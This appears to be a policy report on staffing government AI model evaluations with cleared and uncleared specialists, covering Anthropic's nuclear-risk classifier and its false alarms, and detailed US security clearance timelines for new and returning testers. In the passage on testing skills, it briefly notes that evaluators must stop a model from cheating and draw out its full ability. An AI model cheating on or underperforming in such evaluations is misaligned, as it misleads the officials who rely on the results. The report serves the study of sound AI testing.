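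Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic's report that the classifier works well on real conversations is encouraging but hard to check, because the company has not published an error rate for them.

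Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the project as "security theater". AI Now's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarizes her view that a classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She underrates what a model might work out from public physics, and a company may want to detect someone seeking a weapon even if its model cannot help them. But she is reasonable to doubt whether Claude poses a nuclear risk at all. NNSA's findings could help settle that question, but only people with clearances can read them.

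The project had some later influence. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. In January 2026 the forum listed classifiers as one possible safeguard and set out plans for nuclear security tests that use no classified information. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership*, a later announcement about scientific work with the Energy Department, cited the classifier as a past success that the two could build on.

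A political dispute then put NNSA's testing of Claude at risk without anyone losing a clearance. In February 2026 Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced what happened to the nuclear testing. Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers chemical, biological and cyber risks but has no section on nuclear ones. The tests may have ended, or Anthropic may have stopped reporting them.

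### Whether a few cleared specialists are enough

The argument for a large cleared staff is that uncleared people can measure how well a model does on their own questions but cannot tell whether those questions resemble the real threat. If they overlook a method that only intelligence agencies know about, their results will still look complete, and no outside reviewer will spot the gap. Dividing the work between cleared analysts and uncleared engineers can also cause problems. An analyst who knows little about AI may write a question that tests the wrong thing, and an engineer who cannot read the question cannot fix it. On this view, the same people should understand both the classified information and the model.

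The opposing case is that most of the difficult work is machine learning. Testers must get a model to perform as well as it can, stop it from cheating and work out whether a result is reliable. A LawAI report sorts the talent needed for an AI crisis into eight groups, including model evaluation, hardware and data forensics. All eight are technical skills rather than knowledge of secrets, and the report found that most people who have them work outside government. Requiring every tester to have a clearance would make the tests worse if it excluded many of these people. A few cleared specialists could supply the secret facts and check the results.

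The nuclear work offers evidence both for and against needing cleared people. Anthropic has some of the best AI engineers in the world but left the nuclear testing to NNSA, which is strong evidence that cleared experts were essential. But once those experts had reduced their knowledge to a list NNSA could share, Anthropic's engineers did most of the building and needed NNSA's staff again only to supply examples and check the labels.

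Published work in biology supports having a smaller cleared staff. Anthropic had decided in advance that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, close enough that the company could not rule out a serious risk, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. It based that decision on the trial and other tests by its own staff and outside contractors, and it describes no use of classified intelligence in them. The open cyber tests have been similarly useful. Using a simulated company network, the Commerce Department's testing center and its British counterpart found a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models.

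But published evaluations will always make clearances look less necessary than they are, because companies can publish only the tests that contain no secrets. A fair comparison would give the same model an open test and a classified one and see whether officials reached different conclusions. No agency appears to have published one. If the two tests usually led to the same conclusion, the government could reserve its cleared staff for the cases where they didn't.

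For now, the evidence favors a team of both cleared and uncleared people. Nuclear weapons tests need cleared people at almost every step. Cyber tests need them mainly to bring in secret methods, run the classified version and interpret the results. Most biological and chemical tests don't need them until someone has to compare the results with intelligence. In all three areas, the cleared group should include at least one person who is good at elicitation, because otherwise a model could fail the classified test and nobody present would understand why.

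### A sample team of twelve

The following team could test models in all three domains. It is an illustration, not an agency's staffing plan.

| Post | Number | Clearance | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 1 | Top Secret/SCI | Chooses threats with the intelligence agencies and briefs officials |
| Cyber threat analyst | 1 | Top Secret/SCI | Supplies foreign hackers' methods and interprets cyber results |
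| Cyber task writer (Ruiz) | 1 | Top Secret/SCI | Writes the classified tasks and draws out the model's ability on them |
| Biological and chemical threat analyst | 1 | Top Secret/SCI | Compares results with intelligence on foreign programs |
| Classified-systems engineer | 1 | Top Secret/SCI | Installs the model on the secure network and contains it |
| Nuclear weapons scientist | 1 | Q | Writes the nuclear questions and grades the answers |
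| Nuclear test engineer | 1 | Q | Runs the model at an Energy Department laboratory |
| Elicitation engineers | 2 | None | Develop prompts and tools on unclassified problems |
| Test-software engineer | 1 | None | Builds simulated networks and scoring programs |
| Biologist | 1 | None | Writes and grades tasks based on open science |
| Statistician | 1 | None | Plans the number of attempts and calculates uncertainty |

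Five posts need Top Secret/SCI, two need a Q clearance and five need no clearance. A few people might need more access than the table shows. The nuclear scientist would need access to compartmented intelligence to compare a result with a foreign weapons program, and the team lead would need a Q to read the nuclear results in full.

The Commerce Department's center could borrow three of the seven cleared people through the TRAINS taskforce. An Energy Department laboratory could lend the two Q holders, and the NSA could lend the cyber analyst. The five people without clearances could start at once, building the simulated networks, practicing on the model and running the open biology tests while Ruiz waited for her investigation to finish.

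The cleared posts are hard to cover when someone leaves. If the nuclear scientist left, nobody else on the team would be qualified to confirm a weapons answer, and the nuclear tests would stop until another laboratory scientist took over. The team has two elicitation engineers, so one could continue without the other. To test without interruption, a team would need a second person for each cleared specialty or a standing agreement to borrow one.

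## Clearing a new hire: the steps and how long they take

On the sample team, Ana Ruiz would have to wait for her clearance while her five uncleared colleagues started work. In mid-2026, first-time applicants at defense contractors waited an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. In government figures from about the same time, a Top Secret investigation averaged 60 days. Both figures can be correct because the investigation is only one stage of the process and the 60-day average leaves out the slowest cases.

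### The offer and the form

Once Ruiz has a conditional offer, she fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, drug use and debts. Officials told GAO that applicants typically take three to ten days to complete it, and another two to five if they have to correct it. DCSA officials reported finding mistakes in 5 percent of applications, while officials at the US Agency for International Development reported finding them in half.

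DCSA can still reject a form that has passed the agency's review if it is incomplete, the fingerprints are missing or the agency has ordered the wrong level of investigation. The Performance Accountability Council put the rejection rate at 2.9 percent for April to June 2026, and agencies took an average of 12.5 days to fix each rejected case. That adds only about a third of a day to the average applicant's wait, but missing fingerprints could delay Ruiz by nearly two weeks. CAISSI can prevent most rejections by taking her fingerprints early and having a security officer check the form before submitting it. Ruiz can help by listing her old addresses and foreign trips before the offer arrives.

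### The investigation and the decision

DCSA's investigators lose time when a former colleague is hard to reach or a record is abroad. DCSA (2026) plans to make virtual interviews the default, which should at least reduce travel. CAISSI has little control over this stage beyond making sure Ruiz answers investigators quickly.

The finished report goes to an adjudicator, who decides whether to grant the clearance. For defense contractors' staff, the decision now takes 126 days on average, compared with 97 for the investigation. In March, NISPPAC (2026), the committee where contractors question officials about security rules, heard that one reason was a backlog of about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases awaiting a decision, which built up because DCSA had completed so many investigations.

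DCSA's remedy was to close the simple cases quickly, and it expected much faster decisions by the next quarter. It presented the 126-day average at a later meeting, so the improvement was probably small or late. Taking simple cases first also makes applicants with complicated histories wait longer.

Ruiz would not join that queue, since the Commerce Department normally decides its own cases. Commerce can't relax the standard for her, but it can read her file first. If its adjudicator found a serious problem, Commerce would have to give her written reasons, and this step and her reply could add months. For contractors' staff, Defense Department lawyers check such written statements of reasons. They finish 95 percent of the reviews in under 45 days, and over the past year they rejected 90 of 1,024 statements as factually or legally inaccurate.

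### Compartments and the polygraph

A favorable decision makes Ruiz eligible for Top Secret access, but her test uses compartmented intelligence. CAISSI must nominate her for each compartment, the agency responsible for it must agree, and a security officer must brief her on its rules. The 243-day average does not include the time this takes.

At the March meeting, contractors complained that the military departments had left an inefficient nomination process unchanged for more than a year. A Defense Department official replied that an Air Force pilot program had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent, recovering about $100 million a year in lost working time. An improvement that large suggests that paperwork caused much of the old delay. CAISSI could prepare Ruiz's nomination during her investigation to have it ready for the decision.

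A compartment's owner may also require a polygraph, as the NSA does of its own applicants. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons many Top Secret applicants wait six months to a year, or longer, but gives no average for the polygraph itself. If Ruiz needs one, CAISSI should request an appointment as early as the examining agency allows.

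### How 60 days becomes 243

The published averages for Top Secret cases differ in whom they count, which stages they cover and whether they include slow cases.

| Average | People | Stages | Cases | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Everyone DCSA investigates at the High tier | Investigation | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 |
| 67 days | Everyone DCSA investigates at the High tier | Investigation | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 |
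| 82 days | Everyone DCSA investigates at the High tier | Investigation | All | April–June 2026 |
| 97 days | Defense contractors' staff | Investigation | All | Mid-2026 |
| 148 days | Military, civilian and contractor staff across government | Form, investigation and decision | Fastest 90% | January–March 2026 |
| 227 days | Defense contractors' staff | Form, investigation and decision | Fastest 90% | October–December 2025 |
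| 243 days | Defense contractors' staff | Form, investigation and decision | All | Mid-2026 |

The 60-day figure comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council's main report for the same quarter gives 67 days, with no explanation for the difference. Including the slowest 10 percent of cases raises the average by 15 days, to 82. Counting only defense contractors' staff raises it by another 15, to 97. The other two stages account for the remaining 146 days, with 20 to start the case and 126 to decide it.

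These steps account for the whole 183-day gap, about four-fifths of which comes from counting the other two stages. If the fastest 90 percent of investigations average 67 days and all of them average 82, people in the slowest tenth must still wait an average of about 217 days, or seven months, before anyone starts on the decision.

A Secret clearance requires a shallower investigation than a Top Secret one, but contractors' staff still waited 197 days for it: 21 to start, 59 for the investigation and 117 for the decision. Lowering a test's classification from Top Secret to Secret would therefore bring in a new contractor only about six and a half weeks sooner, though it would also avoid the wait for access to compartments.

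None of these averages quite fits Ruiz, a civilian at the Commerce Department. The contractor figures include DCSA's slow decisions, which she would avoid. The government-wide figure of 148 days leaves out the slowest cases, and it includes a very large number of military recruits, as William Henderson, a retired federal investigator, pointed out in ClearanceJobs. CAISSI could reasonably plan on five to eight months for her Top Secret eligibility, plus more time for the compartments and any polygraph.

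The government-wide figures also suggest that decisions don't have to take long. From January to March 2026, the fastest 90 percent of cases averaged 148 days from start to finish, and the fastest 90 percent of DCSA's investigations averaged 90 days. That leaves roughly 58 days for the other steps, far less than the 146 days that contractors' staff faced. The two averages cover somewhat different cases, so the 58-day estimate is rough, but the gap is large enough to make the contractors' wait look unusually long.

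### Pending cases and official targets

The number of unfinished investigations at DCSA helps predict future delays, because a new case usually waits behind older ones. In April 2018 the government had a backlog of about 725,000 cases, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). DCSA had about 259,000 cases pending in summer 2024 and reached a low of 98,000 in January 2026.

The number then rose again. By the end of June it was 121,000 in the council's main report and more than 152,000 in its supplement. Neither explains the difference, but the supplement may count more of the work that continuous vetting creates. Pending investigations into alerts from this vetting rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. The military and other agencies also requested more new investigations, some for seasonal hiring.

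Investigators would therefore have to divide their time among Ruiz's case, alerts about people cleared years ago, and other agencies' recruits, including some of the roughly 250 whom CISA was waiting to clear in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

The rise upset DCSA's plan, which in the spring was to have about 80,000 pending cases by the end of September, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Even on the lower count, DCSA would have had to cut the total by a third in three months. Investigations were still getting faster in June, but the council warned that the larger number of pending cases could slow them in later quarters.

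Clearances take far longer than the official targets. The council wants a Top Secret case to take 75 days from start to finish and a Secret case 40. For Top Secret, the government as a whole takes about twice that long even with the slowest cases left out, and contractors' staff wait more than three times as long. The main report and the supplement give different targets for the investigation alone. The main report gives 80 days for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases and 45 for all of them, while the supplement gives 60 for the fastest 90 percent. By April to June 2026, DCSA had met the 80-day target, but its average of 82 days for all cases was nearly double the 45-day target.

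### How accurate the figures are

GAO checked the government's clearance data for April to June 2024 at seven agencies. It tested 42 statistics on how long clearances took and found that 36 were inaccurate and that a third of the 42 were off by at least 20 percent.

A mistake at DCSA caused 30 of the 36 errors. The rules required it to remove the 10 percent of cases that took longest overall, then calculate the average for each stage from the remaining cases. DCSA instead removed the slowest 10 percent separately for each stage. A case with a slow start and a quick finish could count toward the overall average but be left out of the average for the opening stage. This made every stage look faster than it was. DCSA's method put the General Services Administration's opening stage at 28 days, when the correct figure was 36.

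The mistake lasted from fiscal 2020 through 2024 and affected 95 percent of the clearances completed across government. It led the Director of National Intelligence's office to conclude wrongly that the Defense Department had met a goal for contractors. DCSA changed its method for fiscal 2025 onward, so the error should not affect the 2026 figures. The older figures were too low, so investigations have probably sped up by more than a simple comparison suggests.

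The data also left out the time applicants spent filling in and correcting the form, which could be up to 15 days. The director's office planned to start counting that time in fiscal 2026, but it is unclear whether the contractors' 20-day opening stage includes it. If it does not, the true wait is closer to 250 days.

In its report for January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council announced that Top Secret investigations were taking 57 days "by the end of the quarter", the fastest in over a decade. Its next report gave 90 days for that same quarter. The lower number may describe only the final weeks, in which case it would be accurate but wouldn't show how long most applicants waited. The 60-day figure appears in the supplements for two quarters in a row, so the later one may simply repeat an old number. GAO (2026) found that the director's office had still not fixed its unreliable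 data.

Averages for all cases are safer for planning than figures for the fastest 90 percent, and a range would be better than either. Henderson wants DCSA to publish the full spread of waiting times every month, because one applicant may finish in 90 days and another in 300.

### Q clearances

The Energy Department reports its own times, which matter for the sample team's two nuclear posts. From January to March 2025, a first L clearance averaged 96 days and a Q reinvestigation averaged 239, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). The average for Q reinvestigations had risen by 31 days in one quarter.

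The 239-day figure is a poor guide for a new hire. An Energy Department official told NISPPAC that the department now reinvestigates Q holders only when continuous vetting turns up something questionable, rather than on a fixed schedule. Its reinvestigations are therefore mostly difficult cases. In early 2025, a first Q took longer than a first L but less time than a reinvestigation, so somewhere between three and eight months.

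Clearing a new hire may be quicker now. DCSA's average time for the fastest 90 percent of High-tier investigations, the kind a Q clearance requires, fell from 163 days in mid-2025 to 67 days a year later. The Energy Department makes its own clearance decisions, so how much time its applicants saved depends on how quickly it makes them.

### Starting work early

Most new hires start work before the final decision. An agency can make a preliminary determination, also called an interim clearance, after checking the form, the fingerprints and the databases most likely to reveal a problem. If it finds nothing worrying, the person starts work while the full investigation continues. From April to June 2026, agencies made these preliminary decisions in an average of 24 days for High-tier posts and 11 for Moderate ones. Both averages are already shorter than the official targets for the end of fiscal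 2028, which are 45 days for most High-tier posts and 25 for Moderate ones. In GAO's 2025 survey, an estimated 45 percent of contractors said they were getting interim decisions faster than before.

The council estimates that about 80 percent of people in vetting start work this way. The estimate is shaky, since only about half of agencies supplied data. It also covers many jobs that involve no secrets. Preliminary determinations jumped that quarter partly because the Agriculture Department tripled its number of the most basic checks. So the 80 percent figure does not mean that four in five Top Secret applicants see classified information early.

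Executive Order 12968 lets an agency grant temporary access before an investigation is complete, but only to the particular kinds of information the job requires. The agency can end that access at once if a problem appears.

Access to SCI is even harder to get, because interim Top Secret eligibility does not automatically include it and the agency that controls the compartment must also accept the risk. The agency can make an exception for urgent work, but it has good reason to hesitate over someone like Ruiz. The unfinished part of her investigation might reveal that a foreign government has leverage over her, and her test would use intelligence that such a government would want.

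If Ruiz gets a favorable interim decision, she might start work within a month or two of submitting her form. She could build the simulated power company's network and perhaps read some less sensitive reports. She probably could not write the questions based on compartmented intelligence, which are the reason CAISSI wants to clear her. Interim access would be more useful for a test at the Secret level, where the material is less tightly restricted.

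### Obstacles common among AI researchers

The citizenship requirement excludes many AI specialists before the process begins. AI researchers who are citizens often have to explain foreign ties, past drug use or money held abroad, which can complicate their cases.

Holding a second passport does not by itself disqualify an American. The adjudicator asks whether the person has put another country's interests first or tried to hide the connection. For relatives and friends abroad, the adjudicator considers whether a foreign government could use the relationship to pressure the applicant or extract information. A cousin who teaches at a Canadian school matters much less than a brother who works for a Chinese state laboratory.

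Ruiz may have studied with people from a dozen countries and written papers with some of them. She must list the foreigners with whom she has close and continuing contact, but not everyone she met at a conference. Investigators may then have to ask about each person she lists. Even if she passes, a compartment's rule against admitting people with foreign-born relatives could keep her out of it.

Drug use complicates clearances partly because state and federal law differ. Marijuana is legal in California, where many AI companies are based, but its recreational use remains illegal under federal law. Adjudicators consider how recent and frequent past use was, and in 2021 the Director of National Intelligence advised that past recreational marijuana use should not decide a case on its own. Federal law does bar agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. Lying about drug use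 on the form can hurt an applicant more than the use itself, because the process depends on the applicant's honesty.

Foreign property, bank accounts and shares in foreign companies raise the same worry about leverage. A small savings account from a year in London is unlikely to matter, but a large stake in a Shanghai start-up could, especially if it makes up most of the applicant's wealth. Shares in an American AI company usually raise a conflict of interest instead, which ethics officials handle separately.

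These issues delay people more often than they exclude them. The director of the Defense Department's hearings office told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That figure probably overstates the chances for AI researchers, because it includes people who already held clearances and had every reason to keep their records clean, and it leaves out those who never applied because they expected to fail. No agency appears to have published approval rates or waiting times for AI specialists. Henderson thinks cases involving foreign ties, drugs or serious money problems can take "dramatically longer" than average, which would put some AI researchers among the slowest tenth.

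CAISSI can reduce the delay by explaining the clearance process to candidates early. A researcher who knows the rules can stop using marijuana, sell a troublesome investment and gather details about foreign contacts before filling in the form.

### Whether AI will speed up the checks

DCSA is using AI in the clearance process. In June 2026, one of its officials said that parts of a background check had gone from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The agency wants AI "to make these little tiny decisions", such as those that might come up in sorting records, and then pass the results to a person.

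That use of AI is plausible because current models can read a long file quickly, and an investigator who doesn't have to sort hundreds of pages can spend more time on interviews. But speeding up individual tasks does not necessarily speed up the whole clearance. If AI cut the contractors' average investigation from 97 days to zero, they would still wait 146 days for the other two stages. Halving the time for decisions would save 63 days, nearly as much as cutting the investigation by two-thirds.

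DCSA does not intend to let AI make those decisions. In its June 2026 plan, the agency promises that "people will own every trust decision" and aims to have at least ten AI projects in regular use, with measurable savings in time or cost, by March 2027. So most of the benefit was still to come when the official spoke.

A simpler automated service, eVetting, already uses fixed rules to approve cases with few or no problems. By June 2026, 39 agencies had adopted it, out of a target of 68. It lets people in some moderate-risk jobs start work more than 20 days sooner. However, the rules the council describes cover the Moderate tier, and Ruiz needs a High-tier investigation. Someone with relatives in three countries would be a poor candidate for automatic approval in any case.

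DCSA's record with software is another reason for caution. Delays to its main new computer system, the National Background Investigation Services, have held up other vetting reforms. In 2026 GAO found that the program's schedule still lacked an analysis of what might cause further delays, according to ExecutiveGov. AI may well shorten the routine parts of Ruiz's investigation within a year or two, but CAISSI should not count on that when it sets her start date.

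## Bringing back someone who has left: when a clearance lapses and how it is restored

Clearing Ana Ruiz from scratch would take roughly five to eight months, so an agency short of testers might do better to rehire a former tester. That person has already passed a full investigation and knows how the classified tests work. How quickly they can return depends mostly on how long they have been away and whether they spent that time in another cleared job.

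### The last day of work

Tom Becker, another fictional example, was a tester at CAISSI with Top Secret/SCI access who resigned on May 29, 2026. On his last day a security officer debriefed him, which meant reminding him what he must keep secret, collecting his badge and removing him from his compartments. The officer then ended his access in the government's records. According to the Army intelligence staff's guidance, *Security Clearances Frequently Asked Questions*, national policy does not let people keep their access after they leave unless a new employer has asked to transfer it. The Army makes a rare exception for retired generals, whom a serving general can readmit for a particular program.

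The nondisclosure agreement Becker signed before he first saw classified material binds him for life unless the government releases him in writing. A separate agreement for compartmented intelligence requires him to submit writing on related subjects for government review before publishing it.

CAISSI must also remove him from continuous vetting. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires agencies to stop the automated checks, and any investigation in progress, once a person neither works for the government nor seeks to. Becker's time away matters mainly because he is unmonitored during it. If police arrest him in 2027, the government may not find out until he applies to come back. If he also served as a military reservist, the Defense Department would take over responsibility for him and the checks would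 continue.

His eligibility stays on record for now. It lapses when the government will no longer restore his access based on his old investigation. A lapse involves no finding against him, but suspension, denial and revocation all involve doubts about a person. An agency suspends someone's access while it looks into a concern, denies eligibility to an applicant, and revokes the eligibility of someone who already has it.

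The clearance questionnaire covers past suspensions, denials and revocations, and ODNI requires a federal official to approve any reinstatement that follows one. SEAD 7, a 2018 directive on transferring clearances, also makes people wait at least a year after a denial or revocation. *The 24-Month Clock*, Jones's guide on a job site for cleared workers, points out that the directive exempts people who simply left their posts.

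A tester who leaves while still on interim access has no final clearance to restore, because the agency will have stopped the investigation before deciding whether to grant one.

### The 24-month rule

People with clearances commonly say a clearance lasts two years after they leave. For former government employees, the two-year limit comes from a regulation that the eCFR dates to January 1998. The regulation, as reprinted by the National Security Law Firm, covers a person who has been out of government employment "for less than two years" and whose investigation is "otherwise current". Before restoring access, the agency must at least review an updated questionnaire and the relevant records. It has to investigate again only if the review suggests the person may no longer meet the standard.

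The regulation does not specify what happens after two years, but agencies have long treated that as the point where a returning person must start again. Army G-2 tells people who have been away for 24 months or more that their new employer will request another investigation. NOAA, the Commerce Department's weather and oceans agency, also uses 24 months in its *ID Badge Requirements*. People who return sooner need at least a fingerprint check, and NOAA normally relies on their existing investigation.

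The eCFR rule for contractors' staff sets no limit in months. Jones traces the two-year rule for contractors to a Defense Department manual that a regulation replaced on February 24, 2021, and concludes that the number is "no longer the law". Jones is right about the text, but the government agency that oversees a company can still apply a two-year limit, because the eCFR rule lets the company restore a returning worker's access only in line with that agency's guidance. Kyzer, who oversees content at ClearanceJobs, wrote in July 2026 that eligibility generally still stays current for two years.

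The contractor rule also distinguishes a break in access from a break in employment. Suppose Becker works for a defense contractor. If his classified project ends and the company moves him to unclassified work, he has a break in access but not in employment. If he needs access again, the company can restore it without further investigation as long as he is still eligible, his investigation is current and nobody knows of anything new against him. During the break, the company must keep reporting any adverse information about him.

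If Becker leaves the company, he has a break in employment. A later employer can give him access on similar terms only if he is still eligible. If the break has ended his eligibility, that employer must wait for a new government decision.

### Re-establishment of trust

The government has written more generous rules for people who return. ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, signed guidance on the "re-establishment of trust" on December 29, 2023, and issued it in January 2024. OPM's *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026) describes the guidance's three bands, for breaks of less than 36 months, 36 months to five years, and more than five years.

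According to ClearanceJobs' *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding*, returners in the shortest band fill in a new questionnaire and give fingerprints, and they need no new investigation unless a concern emerges. In the middle band, DCSA also runs selected checks. The article does not cover the longest band, but ODNI's standards treat people who have been away for "a significant period of time" as new applicants, so they presumably need a full investigation.

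| Time away | Established practice | December 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 months | Updated questionnaire, fingerprints and a records review | New questionnaire and fingerprints |
| 24 to 36 months | New full investigation | New questionnaire and fingerprints |
| 36 months to five years | New full investigation | New questionnaire and selected checks |
| Over five years | New full investigation | Probably a new full investigation |

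The change matters most to people who have been away between two and three years, because it replaces a months-long wait with paperwork. It is less clear whether they can use it yet. OPM's manual, in force since July 30, 2026, directs agencies to the guidance whenever someone has had a break in service. OPM also sells agencies help processing re-establishment cases, which suggests some agencies are already using the procedure.

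But the new bands depend on investigative standards the government published in 2022 and is still introducing. ClearanceJobs reported that the bands would take effect only after DCSA had moved to the new three-tier system, and that the necessary software should be ready by fiscal 2027. The Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY24 Q2* (2024) had set a target of March 2025 and already rated it "at risk". In April 2026 the FBI became the first investigating agency approved to use the new standards, according to the Council, and the rest have until September 2027. DCSA was due to add re-establishment cases to the central records system by September 2026.

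The three-year period formally exists, and some agencies may apply it, but a tester planning a return in 2026 should assume the limit is still 24 months. In July, Kyzer was still describing the three-year period as a future change.

Continuous vetting makes a longer period somewhat safer, as supporters argue, because a person's file is up to date on the day they leave. Under the old system, a Top Secret holder's last investigation could have been nearly five years old by then. But the checks stop when the person leaves, so they don't cover the years that follow. They justify some extra time, though probably less than if they continued. Kyzer would go further and make it easier for people to keep their eligibility while they work outside cleared jobs. Congress has also ordered a study that considered giving veterans five years.

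### The age of the last investigation

Under SEAD 7, an agency need not accept another agency's clearance decision if the investigation behind it is more than seven years old, even if the person has been away only briefly. The agency may still accept the decision, but it must then start a new investigation immediately.

A returner must be within seven years of their investigation and within two years of their departure. In 2029, someone who was investigated in 2023 and left in 2024 would meet the first limit but not the second. Jones calls seven years the real ceiling on reusing a clearance, and *Defense Contractor Layoffs*, on the same site, gives similar advice, which could mislead someone planning a long break.

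People who stay in continuous vetting avoid this problem. OPM's manual treats their investigation as current, whatever its date, and requires agencies to accept it if it was thorough enough for the new post.

### Compartments, polygraphs and Q clearances

Even if Becker's Top Secret eligibility were restored, CAISSI would have to nominate him again for each of his compartments, as it would a new hire. According to ClearanceJobs' *Can a security clearance be reinstated after it has been terminated?*, people who need special access may have to submit a new questionnaire after only 60 days without that access, or if the job requires a polygraph. A tester could therefore be well within the 24-month limit for Top Secret and still face a delay before seeing the intelligence used in the test.

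Q clearances can be even harder to restore. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 25.29 Reinstatement of access authorization* (1997) allows reinstatement within 24 months only if the person never left their employer, so a weapons scientist who resigned could not use this route even a month later. The last investigation must be no more than five years old for a Q clearance, or ten for an L, and nothing adverse may have come to light. The holder must also sign a new security acknowledgment and wait for written confirmation before seeing any classified material.

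The Commission's rule applies mainly to people who work for the companies it licenses or for their contractors. A scientist returning to Los Alamos would fall under the Energy Department's separate rules, so the Commission's conditions are only a rough guide to what the sample team's two Q holders would face.

### How long reinstatement takes

No agency appears to have published average wait times for people who return. The Performance Accountability Council reports how long new applicants wait and how quickly agencies make interim decisions, but it gives no separate figure for returning applicants. In January 2024, GAO found that neither ODNI nor OPM had reliable data on whether agencies accept each other's decisions.

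The existing time targets are for accepting a clearance that is still current. SEAD 7 gives an agency five business days to decide. *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* (Knouff, 2026), a memo from OPM's suitability director, set a goal of three days for agencies in qualifying cases. Neither target shows how long a person with a gap in their record waits.

Poor records can add to the delay. The government's databases cannot fully store several kinds of vetting decision about the same person, so a former tester may appear never to have passed the separate check on suitability for federal employment. Agencies used to do extra work to make up for the missing record, such as waiting for an old file. In September 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council, OPM let them rely on an existing favorable security decision instead, if the earlier investigation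 was at the right tier or higher and there is no unresolved alert or other problem that bears on the new job.

Someone who returns within the time limit needs a questionnaire, fingerprints and a records check. Agencies use similar checks to make interim decisions about new Top Secret hires, and those decisions take 24 days on average. CAISSI could therefore plan on about a month for eligibility, plus any wait for access to compartments or a polygraph. This estimate comes from a similar process, and some cases will take much longer.

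### Three returns

Suppose DCSA finished investigating Becker in January 2023, using a questionnaire he had submitted in October 2022. He left on May 29, 2026, so his 24-month period ends on May 29, 2028, and his 36-month period ends a year later.

**He returns after 10 months.** CAISSI offers him his old job on March 29, 2027. He submits an updated questionnaire and fingerprints, and Commerce reviews them along with his file. His investigation is just over four years old. If nothing troubling has happened since he left, he could have his Top Secret eligibility back by the end of April. CAISSI should start nominating him for his compartments as soon as he accepts, since he has been without access for well over 60 days. He could work on unclassified tasks while he waits.

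**He returns after 30 months.** The offer comes on November 29, 2028, six months after the old limit. Under the established practice, he needs a full new investigation and, at mid-2026 speeds, would regain his eligibility between late April and late July 2029. Under the new guidance, he needs only the questionnaire and fingerprints, and could regain it by early January 2029.

By then every investigating agency should be using the new standards, so the shorter route is more likely. But the reform has missed deadlines before, so Becker should get a written answer from Commerce's security office before relying on the shorter route. A colleague who left in June 2024 and wants to return in December 2026 has also been away for 30 months, but would probably need the full investigation because the new system is not yet in general use.

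**He spends the 30 months in a cleared post at a contractor.** Becker joins MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC, on June 1, 2026, in a job requiring Top Secret access. The laboratory takes over his eligibility and he goes back into continuous vetting. Under DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026), the date of his last questionnaire determines when he must submit the next one, so he updates it in October 2027. When CAISSI hires him back in November 2028, he has no gap to explain. Commerce can accept his existing eligibility without a new investigation, but CAISSI must still arrange his access to its compartments.

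The third route depends on the job, because a contractor can keep Becker cleared only if it needs him for classified work. A job testing models at an AI company with no such work would not help him. A job that requires only a Secret clearance might not fully preserve his status. The chart in OPM's manual, which compares a person's current post with the new one, calls for a High-tier investigation when someone moves up from a Secret-level post.

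Becker could work for the contractor part time as a consultant. The contractor rule treats consultants as the company's employees for security purposes, although they can see classified material only on the company's premises or during authorized visits. If he stopped consulting in November 2027, his time away would count from then instead of from May 2026.

### Revocation by political decision

These three cases apply when officials judge someone returning on their record. Since January 2025, the president and the director of national intelligence have also taken clearances away from people they named, without the usual individual review.

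On his first day back in office, Trump issued Executive Order 14152, which revoked any clearances held by 49 former intelligence officials and by John Bolton, his former national security adviser. The 49 had signed a letter in 2020 saying that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. In March 2025 a presidential memorandum withdrew access from another group that included Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them of politicizing or leaking intelligence, among other abuses.

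Two of the cases come close to AI testing. In an April 2025 memorandum, Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run CISA during Trump's first term and had rejected his claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Krebs had long since left government and worked at the security company SentinelOne. The memorandum also suspended the clearances of his colleagues there, fewer than ten of whom held one, according to the company. Gabbard's list included Vinh Nguyen, who was still working at the NSA as its chief data scientist and was one of its leading experts on AI.

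Courts have traditionally left clearance decisions to the executive branch. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot review the merits of a decision to deny one. That same year, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims. People who lose a clearance for political reasons therefore have a better chance arguing that the government punished them for their speech than arguing that they can be trusted.

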